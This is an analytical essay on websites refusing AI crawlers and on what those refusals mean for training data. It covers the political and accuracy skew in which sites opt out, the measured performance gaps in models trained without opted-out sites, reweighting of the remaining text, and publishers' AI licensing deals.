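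The change was much larger among the domains that supply the most text. Their refused share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and for news sites alone it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. These figures count a domain as refusing if it turned away any of the organisations. In the part of C4 that comes from its largest domains, sites refused OpenAI access to 25.9 percent of tokens, Google's AI crawler to 9.8 percent and Meta to 4.1 percent. A little-known developer could therefore comply with every file and still collect far more text than OpenAI.

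Longpre and colleagues also read the sites' terms of service and found that about 45 percent of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use. Most crawlers don't check these terms, although a court might consider them. The robots.txt figures may be somewhat low, because Liu and colleagues estimated that the audit's software misread about one file in ten and missed many refusals. The software's developers have since corrected it.

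Longpre and colleagues forecast that refusals would keep rising, but Liu and colleagues saw the rise level off in 2024 and partly reverse among the most popular websites. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites stopped refusing GPTBot, many of them after their owners signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Some publishers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, now admit the crawlers of OpenAI, which pays them, and refuse others, partly as a way to bargain.

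### Neutral and partisan outlets

The most detailed evidence on politics comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. In September 2025 they fetched robots.txt from the million most visited websites in Google Chrome. Of these sites, 10.6 percent completely refused GPTBot and 9.5 percent completely refused CCBot. Popular sites refused more often, and 25.2 percent of the top thousand refused GPTBot. News and entertainment sites also refused more often, at over 14 percent, compared with 4.0 percent of shopping sites.

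Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then sorted sites by politics in two ways. For 3,668 news outlets, they used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers assess political bias and factual accuracy. For 15,200 domains of all kinds, they used an audience score that Robertson and colleagues published in 2018. Robertson's team matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and recorded which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. The score runs from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for one that only Republicans shared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a site hyperpartisan if it scores −0.5 or lower, or +0.5 or higher.

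| Method | Group | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' rating of bias | Neutral | 58.0% |
| | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Reviewers' rating of accuracy | High | 55.4% |
| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Audience | Balanced | 18.5% |
| | Strongly left | 7.3% |
| | Strongly right | 7.0% |

Partisan sites refuse AI crawlers less often than centrist ones, whether a site's leaning is measured by reviewers' ratings or by its audience. By the reviewers' ratings, left-leaning outlets refuse nearly five times as often as right-leaning ones, but by audience there is practically no difference. This discrepancy may be entirely due to the samples, since the audience scores cover far more than news. Even so, it is much safer to conclude that AI crawlers get less text from the centre than to conclude that they get more from the right.

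The gap by audience is also recent. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 2.6 percent of balanced sites and 3.0 percent of partisan sites refused CCBot. Balanced sites were therefore not more protective of their text in general, and the later gap seems to have something to do with AI.

### Did refusals make FineWeb more partisan?

Some kinds of websites refuse AI crawlers more often than others, so refusals filter training data unevenly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined whether this had changed FineWeb, an open English training corpus that Hugging Face filters from Common Crawl and releases in instalments. By audience score, the hyperpartisan share of its tokens rose from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31.0 percent in 2025. That share presumably counts only tokens from sites with a score, as most websites have none.

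It is possible to work out roughly how much of a rise the refusals should produce. If partisan sites start with a share $s$ of the text, and fractions $b_p$ of partisan text and $b_c$ of balanced text then disappear, the new partisan share is

$$s'=\frac{s(1-b_p)}{s(1-b_p)+(1-s)(1-b_c)}$$

Of every 100 tokens, 27.7 are partisan and 72.3 are balanced. Removing about 7.15 percent of the partisan tokens (midway between the left and right refusal rates) and 18.5 percent of the balanced ones leaves 25.7 and 58.9. The partisan share is then 25.7 out of 84.6, or 30.4 percent, close to the 31.0 percent that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti observed.

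The match is only suggestive, because the refusal rates are percentages of domains and the shares are percentages of tokens. The calculation assumes that refusing sites are average in size, but popular sites refuse more often and probably hold more text. If the balanced sites that refuse held 40 percent of all text from balanced sites, the same calculation would give a partisan share of 37 percent, well above the observed figure. If they held only 10 percent, it would give 28 percent.

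Another measurement by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggests that a site's size does matter. In FineWeb-Edu, the "educational" subset of FineWeb, over 20 percent of the tokens that CCBot collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse it, compared with the 9.5 percent of popular domains that refuse it. The example also uses rates for GPTBot, although CCBot collects FineWeb's text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report similar results for CCBot. Partisan sites may also have published more in 2025 than in 2020. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the rise "without inferring causation", which seems right.

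The size of the rise is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to its discussion section, the strongly left share rose by 54.6 percent and the strongly right share by 43.5 percent from before 2023 to after, while the balanced share fell by 11.3 percent. If those groups make up all the scored text, the partisan share must have risen from around 19 percent to about 28, not from 27.7 to 31.0. A passage on news outlets gives two other increases, from 18.9 to 22.4 percent for the hyperpartisan left and from 19.3 to 24.8 percent for the hyperpartisan right. Different dates and samples may explain some of these discrepancies. All the versions show a rise, but the 3.3-point increase is the smallest and the only one with clear start and end values for the audience measure.

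A more direct test would be to delete every page in the 2020 instalment that came from a site that later refused CCBot, then recalculate the partisan share. This would avoid the problem of size, and any change would be due to the refusals alone.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared five million sentences each from left, right and balanced sites in a 2025 instalment, looking for words that appear together unusually often. Words unusually common near "immigrant" included "Republicans", "border" and "detention" in left-leaning text, and "illegal", "border" and "Trump" in right-leaning text. Models learn from such pairings, so a few more points of partisan text could plausibly affect them, but the comparison did not test any models. The researchers also tested whether refusals had lowered FineWeb's educational quality and found no decline. The share of text that passed FineWeb-Edu's threshold rose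 from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

### Reputable news and misinformation

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026), a larger study, supports the link between a site's factual accuracy and its refusal of AI crawlers. It checked whether 3,369 reputable news websites and 710 misinformation websites refused any of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent by January 2024, while the share of misinformation sites rose only from 4.6 to 9.2 percent between September 2023 and May 2025.

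Reputable publishers also seem to follow the news about crawlers. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had given PerplexityBot partial access blocked it completely.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues conclude that popularity alone does not explain why reputable sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Reputable sites tend to have more visitors, and popular sites refuse more often, so the researchers compared the popularity rankings of the refusing sites in each group. The rankings were similar among roughly the 10,000 most popular websites but differed below that. The researchers also checked by hand the 14 working misinformation sites in the top 10,000 and found that ten did not completely ban any AI crawler.

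Four of those 14 sites (29 percent) refused, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, so popularity probably explains part of the gap. Fourteen sites are too few to show how much. Comparing refusal rates between reputable and misinformation sites of the same rank would be a better test.

Sites can also refuse crawlers without using robots.txt. A server can decline to send pages to any program that gives a crawler's name, even if robots.txt allows that crawler. Liu and colleagues found that 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked programs using two crawler names linked to Anthropic in this way. Only 2 percent of the blocking sites also named those crawlers in robots.txt, so studies of the file alone miss nearly all of them.

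Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested whether sites block ClaudeBot by requesting each homepage under a neutral name and then as ClaudeBot. 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites turned ClaudeBot away. Many more reputable sites refused ClaudeBot in robots.txt, at 42 percent compared with only 3 percent of misinformation sites. Counting both methods, between 42 and 67 percent of reputable sites and between 26 and 29 percent of misinformation sites were closed to ClaudeBot, depending on how many sites used both. Reputable sites were therefore perhaps twice as likely as misinformation sites to be closed to ClaudeBot, compared with about 14 times as likely when only robots.txt is counted.

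The result may be particular to ClaudeBot. When the requests came from "anthropic-ai", 18.0 percent of reputable sites and 10.2 percent of misinformation sites blocked them. Many misinformation sites also may not have chosen to block ClaudeBot themselves. Liu and colleagues found that Weebly, a web hosting company, blocks ClaudeBot and Bytespider on its customers' sites. But the text is missing from a corpus either way, and nobody seems to have measured how this kind of blocking varies with a site's politics.

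Both studies of news outlets take their categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they do not independently confirm each other on accuracy. Its ratings rest on human judgement and mostly cover English-language outlets. They also reflect sourcing and editorial transparency. An organisation with professional staff probably finds these easier, and is also more likely to have someone who maintains robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compare only reputable and unreliable outlets, leaving out those in the middle of the scale. The audience scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of an outlet, and they give a smaller difference, about 2.6 to 1 between balanced and partisan sites. But they don't measure accuracy, and they describe what American Twitter users shared in or before 2018.

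### Why sites differ

The simplest explanation is how each site makes money. A newspaper that sells subscriptions loses something if a chatbot can supply its reporting for free, while a site that runs on donations or aims to persuade people benefits whenever its text is copied. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on 24.6 percent of the 2,000 domains that supply the most text and on 1.6 percent of randomly chosen domains. In the same two groups, 26.5 and 3.4 percent refused AI crawlers. These figures are consistent with the explanation, but they compare groups and don't prove that the sites with paywalls are the ones that refuse.

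Shops refuse GPTBot at about the same rate (4.0 percent) as outlets with low factual accuracy (3.7 percent). Shops want customers to find them, and their choices have little to do with politics or truth. Low refusal rates among unreliable outlets therefore need not reflect a plan to influence AI.

A few sites seem to want AI companies to have their text. Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites that explicitly allowed GPTBot in their robots.txt. Some had licensing deals and some were shops, but the list also included popular right-wing misinformation sites. They suggest that these sites may hope to spread misinformation to language models, though this is a guess. A site with that aim doesn't need to allow GPTBot explicitly, since leaving robots.txt alone has the same effect.

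Website owners also need to know how to refuse AI crawlers and have a hosting service that lets them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that over 97 percent wanted some way to keep AI crawlers out, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites. Most ran on a few hosting services, which largely determined whether the sites refused AI crawlers. Carbonmade refused them for all its customers. Squarespace offered a setting to refuse them, which 17 percent of its artists had turned on. None of the artists' sites on the other leading services refused them. Unlike large publishers, which have lawyers and engineers to deal with crawlers, these artists depend on what their hosting company chooses.

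The number of refusals can thus overstate the number of decisions. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) distinguishes owners who write their own robots.txt file from those who copy one, switch on a setting or inherit a platform's default, and cites an estimate that software generates at least 10 percent of all such files. The three reputable news sites with the longest lists are all regional American newspapers, and they appear to share one list, since each refuses exactly 54 AI crawlers. If newspaper chains share files, a few head offices may account for much of the 60 percent.

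### What refusing costs a publisher

Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers Business School and Ron Berman of the Wharton School estimate that news publishers that refuse AI crawlers lose about 7 percent of weekly visits within six weeks. This estimate, from April 2026, replaced the one in an early version of their paper, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). Trade publications have reported the earlier figure, a 23 percent loss of traffic. Magazine Manager's *To Block, Or Not To Block* quotes the early version's summary, which gave a 14 percent loss of human visitors. PPC Land attributes the difference between the two versions to a switch from monthly to weekly data and to updated methods.

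Zhao and Berman followed 30 large newspaper sites up to May 2024, when Google added AI summaries to its search results. Around three quarters of the sites refused an OpenAI crawler at some point, but they started at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare each site's traffic before and after it began refusing with that of sites that had not yet done so. They estimated traffic losses of between 6 and 8 percent using three separate data sources. Only one of the three estimates has a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero, and that interval runs from under 1 percent to about 13 percent.

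The comparison is fairly sound. The papers that refused had not been losing traffic beforehand relative to the others, and when Zhao and Berman assigned false starting dates at random, none of the 50 draws in each exercise produced a loss as large as the real one. Their explanation is less convincing. They think chatbots mentioned the refusing papers less often, so fewer readers went to them directly. But they acknowledge that AI tools sent publishers little traffic before May 2024, and a robots.txt file can't remove anything from a model that has already finished training. For a paper to lose 7 percent of its visits in six weeks this way, many readers would have had to be visiting newspapers because chatbots' live searches had mentioned them.

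The loss also stops being statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and it appears mainly among the largest publishers. The estimated loss is about half as big for publishers ranked 51st to 100th and could easily be zero, while the estimate for those ranked 101st to 500th is a slight gain. Most news outlets are smaller than these, so the study gives them no clear reason to unblock the crawlers.

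## Does leaving out those websites change the model?

A model trained without the sites that opted out may know less than one trained on everything the crawler collected. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference in performance the data compliance gap.

Fan and colleagues began with FineWeb-Edu, which still contained older pages from sites that have since refused crawlers. They removed documents from sites that, in January 2025, refused crawlers on a list that included GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. This removed 8 percent of the corpus's tokens. The remaining text had a smaller share of news, science and technology and a larger share of personal blogs, but the mix otherwise hardly changed.

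The 8 percent is well below the 20 percent or more that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, perhaps mostly because they sampled only popular websites.

### Two models, ten tests

Fan and colleagues then trained one model on each version. Both had 1.5 billion parameters and read 100 billion tokens, so the model with the smaller corpus got different text but no less training. They trained another model on a version that also lacked the news publishers discussed below. These are the percentages of correct answers on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

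| Training text | Average of ten tests | WinoGrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The results show no sign of a real difference between the model trained without the opted-out sites and the one trained on everything. The model trained without them scored 0.3 points higher across all ten tests, but that lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two nouns a sentence refers to, where guessing scores 50. On the other nine tests, the model trained on everything was ahead by 0.3 points.

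The model trained without opted-out sites did score lower on some parts of Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by the kind of knowledge they need. It did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical and scientific sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Both explanations are guesses. The gaps were smaller in models that had trained for longer.

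The evidence for a loss of medical knowledge is better. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text and trained it on another 100 billion. One version of the extra text included pages from nine medical sites that had opted out, such as WebMD and BioMed Central. Those pages raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news or mathematics instead changed these scores by at most 1.1 points, so the medical gain is probably more than noise. In a much shorter run, though, the medical pages did not improve the biomedical research score.

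The same procedure showed no clear benefit from news, but the ten news sites supplied only about 1 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion from the nine medical sites.

### What if every newspaper refused?

Fan and colleagues simulated this by removing 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, which reduced its tokens by about another 4 percent. The average score barely changed, as the table shows. Scores on Pinocchio's questions about facts that change and about political claims did not fall either, although newspapers should matter most for these questions.

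The researchers attribute this to other sites republishing the articles. They searched both corpora for documents that shared 50 consecutive words with text on nytimes.com, and found matches in 0.354 percent of documents in the full corpus and 0.267 percent in the compliant one. If the number of documents fell in proportion to the number of tokens, the compliant corpus kept about 70 percent of the matching documents. For example, it kept a Times article about a Google quantum computing laboratory because an Italian communications blog that did not refuse crawlers had reposted it.

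By the same calculation, more than 80 percent remains for Medical Xpress, a site that reprints university press releases and agency stories. Blocking the site removes its copy of a press release but not the university's own.

Republication does get around an opt-out, but these figures exaggerate how much of the Times remains in the training data. A run of 50 words can be a quotation, and a document that quotes one paragraph counts the same as one that copies the whole article. People also choose which articles to repost. A blog might repost a newspaper's technology stories and ignore its coverage of strikes, so republication could preserve many facts while changing the mix of news.

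The tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect the loss. Sources that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly for accuracy supplied only 0.46 percent of FineWeb's tokens in a 2020 release and 0.26 percent in 2025, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Removing so little text is unlikely to affect a model's score on a school science test, even if it changes what the model knows about the news.

For a more direct test, Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Times articles. The model trained on everything got 28.9 percent right, the one without opted-out sites 27.5 percent, and the one without any of the listed news publishers 27.3 percent. Guessing would get 25 percent. The scores fall in the order one would expect if opt-outs reduced a model's knowledge, but with 1,000 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the differences could easily be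 chance. GPT-4o, a far more capable model, got 89.8 percent without seeing the articles. The small models had learned so little of what the questions asked that leaving out sites could hardly lower their scores.

Some tests can't detect the loss because their makers also respect opt-outs. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, many about niche facts that only a few websites contain. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed every question whose source page belonged to a publisher that used an AI opt-out from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855, or by 30.4 percent. A developer who uses the revised set to test a model trained without those publishers' pages won't find out whether it could have answered the removed questions.

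### Apertus

The largest model built this way is Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. It comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe applying current opt-outs to old crawls. They listed the million English and the million non-English domains that supply the most text, and fetched the robots.txt file of each one still online in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the pages it covered from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages.

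Sites with no available robots.txt stayed in, and this default can greatly change how much data is removed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of the model, which also handles images and sound. For one collection of web pages with images, the same opt-out rule removed roughly 2 percent, while keeping only domains whose robots.txt the developers had on file would have removed roughly 96 percent. The rule also needs a web address to check, but some datasets record only where an image is hosted or the name of another dataset. The developers note that they can't apply site-level opt-outs to those datasets.

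Here are the average scores of the original Apertus base models and some others of similar size. Llama comes from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data.

| Model | General language tests | Factual knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 |
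| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model performs about as well as its rivals, helped by factual tests that cover many languages and regions. The larger 70B model is clearly behind on facts, but it may have been undertrained. Xu and colleagues later found that doubling its learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, gave better results, and concluded that the original rate was probably too low. The missing websites could also contribute, since larger models have more capacity to absorb what those sites contain. Apertus also differs from its rivals in its languages, its filters and a training method that discourages reciting text word for word.

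Apertus therefore shows that developers can honour opt-outs retroactively and still get a useful model, but it doesn't measure the compliance gap. Measuring the gap would require a second Apertus trained on the refused pages as well, and neither report describes one. The only exact measurements of the gap are still from models with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Training only on openly licensed text

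A stricter policy is to use only text whose owners have given permission. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under a licence letting anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They compared it with other corpora by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge but much worse on everyday reasoning, such as predicting what happens next in an ordinary scene.

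Kandpal and colleagues point to research showing that the scene test depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, of which the Common Pile has little. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, both models scored 42.0 on the same test. The two policies leave out nearly opposite kinds of text. Opt-outs remove text from large professional publishers but leave text by hobbyists, who rarely opt out. A licence requirement removes most hobbyist writing, because it rarely carries a licence, and leaves research papers, Wikipedia, old books and a great deal of government text. In the Common Pile, the government text includes US federal regulations, patents, court decisions and British parliamentary debates. Relying on this text looks a lot like Herman and Chomsky's sourcing filter, since public bodies supply it in bulk and it is free and legally safe. It could give a model an official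 outlook, though the benchmarks don't test for one.

Openly licensed text is also limited in quantity. Kandpal and colleagues also trained two models with 7 billion parameters, which were competitive with older models that had similar training budgets. But to reach 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed German collection to date, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is about a hundredth of what Apertus trained on.

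A Norwegian project found that training on publishers' text affects a model's performance. Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and the National Library had digitised almost every Norwegian book and most newspapers. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without this material, for the same number of steps. Books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, while fiction seemed to harm it.

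This result is compatible with the one for FineWeb-Edu. Publishers' text made up about a third of the larger Norwegian corpus, while opt-outs removed only 8 percent of the English one. Much of the publishers' text came from print archives and paywalled sites, so there were probably few copies elsewhere on the web. The larger corpus also contained more text in other languages and was repeated fewer times during training, so the publishers' text may not explain all of the improvement.

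### Old archives and recent events

As far as anyone can tell, most developers don't apply opt-outs retroactively, so a new refusal has little effect on their training data at first. Suppose Common Crawl has collected a newspaper since the start of 2013, the paper publishes the same amount every year, and it starts refusing the crawler in the middle of 2023. A year later, the archive lacks about 9 percent of what the paper has published since 2013. By the end of 2026 it lacks 25 percent, including all of the paper's coverage of events in 2025.

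Text from other sources is also least likely to cover recent events. Reposts may appear within hours, but books and court judgments take months or years. Developers can make up for some of this with retrieval or by paying for the missing text.

The experiments so far are poorly suited to detecting this loss. One of the tests that Fan and colleagues used draws on Reuters articles from 2021 onwards, but it was published by 2023, so it covers nothing later. Their full corpus also lacked every page that a site had closed to Common Crawl before the crawler arrived, so neither model saw that text and the measured gap doesn't reflect its absence. The gap could therefore widen over time, even if no more websites refuse.

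Building on an existing model can also delay the effect of an opt-out. The developers of Apertus 1.5 started from the original Apertus models instead of training from scratch. If a site opted out after January 2025, they could exclude it from the new training text, but the new model might still retain what the original models had learned from it.

### Knowledge and viewpoint

All of these comparisons test knowledge or reasoning. Pinocchio's political questions come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and test whether a model can tell true claims from false ones. The 28 Norwegian tasks include one on bias about race, religion, gender and similar attributes, but none on political positions. None of these teams trained matched models with and without opted-out sites and then compared the political positions in their answers, for example on immigration or trade unions, and quite possibly nobody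 has.

The small compliance gap is weak evidence about whether opt-outs change a model's viewpoint. A model can learn a fact from a few remaining copies, but its slant probably depends more on how often the corpus presents a subject in a particular way. Opt-outs change those proportions because partisan outlets opt out less often than neutral ones. The effect would also be hard to detect with FineWeb-Edu, because its filter for educational text had probably already removed much of the political commentary.

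Comparing released assistants' answers to political questions would not establish whether leaving out those websites changes a model either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues gathered about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects and trained Apertus to favour answers that fit a charter based on Swiss constitutional values. Apertus's answers to a political questionnaire would therefore reflect the charter as well as the corpus.

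A better experiment would train several pairs of base models on FineWeb, with and without the opted-out sites, and ask them all the same political questions. Several pairs are necessary because two training runs can differ by chance, as the WinoGrande scores suggest. A university could run this experiment with models of 1.5 billion parameters, although models that small may not give stable answers to political questions.

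### Reweighting what remains

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call on developers to correct the skew that refusals cause. One possible correction is to give more weight to the kinds of sites that refuse most, much as pollsters give more weight to groups that seldom answer. If a fraction $b_g$ of the text from group $g$ is missing, the developer multiplies the weight of the rest by

$$w_g=\frac{1}{1-b_g}$$

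In the earlier estimate for FineWeb, refusals removed about 7 percent of partisan text and 18.5 percent of balanced text. Weighting the remaining partisan text by 1.08 and the remaining balanced text by 1.23 would return the partisan share from 30.4 percent to its original 27.7 percent. This adjustment is mild and takes almost no effort to apply.

Reweighting gets harder when refusals are common. If the 58 percent of neutral news outlets that refuse GPTBot held 58 percent of neutral news text, the remaining text would need a weight of 2.4, compared with 1.04 for right-leaning outlets. Repeating text two or three times is probably harmless, since the Norwegian models were trained that way throughout. The bigger problem is that the outlets that allow GPTBot may differ from those that refuse it. The formula treats a small neutral site that never edited its robots.txt as a substitute for a national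 newspaper with foreign correspondents. It would also overcorrect wherever republished copies had already replaced some of the missing text.

Someone also has to decide which sites are neutral. Even with perfect ratings, the method would only restore the mix that existed before the refusals, and that mix had its own slant.

Reweighting also can't replace a missing report. If the regional newspaper that covered the port strike opts out, giving other neutral papers more weight trains the model more heavily on what they published, and perhaps none of them sent a reporter to the port.

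## Whose text do AI companies pay for?

A newspaper that refuses AI crawlers can still offer its text for sale. A few publishers now earn tens of millions of dollars a year from AI companies. But many of the deals don't mention training and may have no effect on any training corpus.

### What a licence covers

A training licence lets a developer add a publisher's articles to its corpus. A retrieval licence lets a chatbot fetch articles when someone asks a question, and usually also lets it display summaries or short extracts with the outlet's name and a link.

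If the regional newspaper sold OpenAI a training licence, the next model could learn from the report on the port strike but would probably never mention the newspaper. If the newspaper sold only retrieval and display rights, ChatGPT could summarise the report and link to it until the contract ended, but the underlying model would learn little or nothing from it.

Le Monde has sold both kinds. Its 2024 deal with OpenAI includes training, while its 2025 deal with Perplexity excludes it. These are some of the main deals on a list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette:

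| Seller and buyer | Date | Training | Live answers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes, archive from 1985 | Not at first | Undisclosed |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | Dec 2023 | Yes | Yes, including paywalled articles | Undisclosed |
| Reddit, Google | Feb 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | About $60m a year |
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Over $250m in five years |
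| Washington Post, OpenAI | April 2025 | Not mentioned | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Le Monde, Perplexity | May 2025 | No | Yes | Undisclosed |
| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | Yes | Yes | $20m to $25m a year |
| Condé Nast and Hearst, Amazon | July 2025 | Not mentioned | In a shopping assistant | Undisclosed |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | Unclear, but covers the archive | Yes | Up to $50m a year |

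Most of the contracts are confidential, so "not mentioned" doesn't necessarily mean "no". According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), these contracts often give the publisher access to the AI company's tools, so part of the payment may be in software.

Training seems to matter less in newer AI licensing deals. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive, has logged 99 deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. The decline may be smaller than these figures suggest, since a deal can include training without emphasising it.

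### Prices in late 2026

Counts of the deals vary widely. In late November, Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed more than 40 deals with publishers, fewer than half of Kelly's total. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number at about 280, but it includes deals with copyright owners of every kind.

The market is still growing. In November 2026, Anthropic signed a deal with the Associated Press, the first news publisher it has paid (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). At the end of that month, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported another multi-year agreement.

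News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, may be getting up to $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta combined. Most publishers get far less. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. Future, a British magazine company, described its OpenAI deal as "not financially material".

Reported prices are a poor guide to what a typical publisher could earn, because the largest deals are the ones that make news. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that News Corp made a good deal, but that other publishers are wrong to treat it as a baseline.

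Book and academic publishers mainly sell AI companies their back catalogues. Microsoft paid Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, over $10 million at the start of a 2024 agreement, with three annual payments to follow. In 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year deal at $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. The buyer was reportedly Microsoft.

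Two other large sellers didn't write the text they sell. Google pays Reddit for its users' discussions. Wikipedia's volunteers publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their work for free, but companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft pay the Wikimedia Foundation's service, Wikimedia Enterprise, to deliver it quickly and reliably.

### Who can sell

A former Google executive quoted in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* says OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Its early European partners fit this description fairly well: Axel Springer in Germany, Le Monde in France and Prisa in Spain. Google has signed a handful more, while Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. Indian publishers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI had signed deals in other countries but none in India, according to Press Gazette.

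When chatbots cite licensed publishers, they mostly cite American ones. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) matched 91 deals to 314 publisher websites and counted how often seven AI search products cited them in June 2026. English-language sites received 88.7 percent of the citations and North American sites 73.0 percent. Five media groups received 69 percent. These shares partly reflect which questions the study tracked.

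Whether a newspaper gets a deal can depend more on who owns it than on its size. Gannett's deal with Perplexity covers more than 200 local titles, most of which would have had little chance of getting a contract on their own. An independent paper of the same size has no parent company to negotiate for it. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position, because large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them.

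AI companies have made deals with news outlets on both sides of politics. Meta's December 2025 partners included CNN, Le Monde, Fox News, The Daily Caller and The Washington Examiner. Deals vary more by type of owner. The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has no deal on Press Gazette's list and has threatened to sue Perplexity.

Danish publishers tried to overcome the size problem by negotiating together. Their organisation, DPCMO, represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with search engines, but the Reuters Institute reports that it had no deal with most of the major AI companies and sued OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI can still refuse to sign with the whole group, even though collective bargaining prevents it from signing only the largest Danish newspaper.

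Reporters and forum users have even less power, since they usually don't own what they wrote or can't sell it separately. But *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists Le Monde as the first publisher to share AI revenue directly with its journalists, who get 25 percent.

### Why buyers prefer a few large archives

Every contract has a fixed cost. Suppose a deal costs a developer $200,000 to negotiate and manage, and each article is worth 50 cents to the developer. An archive of five million articles is worth $2.5 million, which leaves $2.3 million to bargain over. A regional newspaper's 200,000 articles are worth only $100,000, so the developer would lose money on the contract even if the newspaper charged nothing for them.

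A paywalled or undigitised archive is easier to sell to an AI developer than an open website, even a larger one, because the developer can already get the website's text. Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, offered OpenAI a licence for more than six billion words. According to its founder, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in datasets that were not easily accessible online.

News also has close substitutes. Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts, and several outlets usually cover the same event. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four chatbots with web search about 140 recent Canadian articles. The answers covered distinctive reporting from 64 percent of paywalled articles and 70 percent of free ones, and the chatbots had apparently found most of these stories elsewhere. A newspaper's account of a press conference is worth very little because other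 outlets report it too, but an exclusive investigation gives the paper something scarce to sell.

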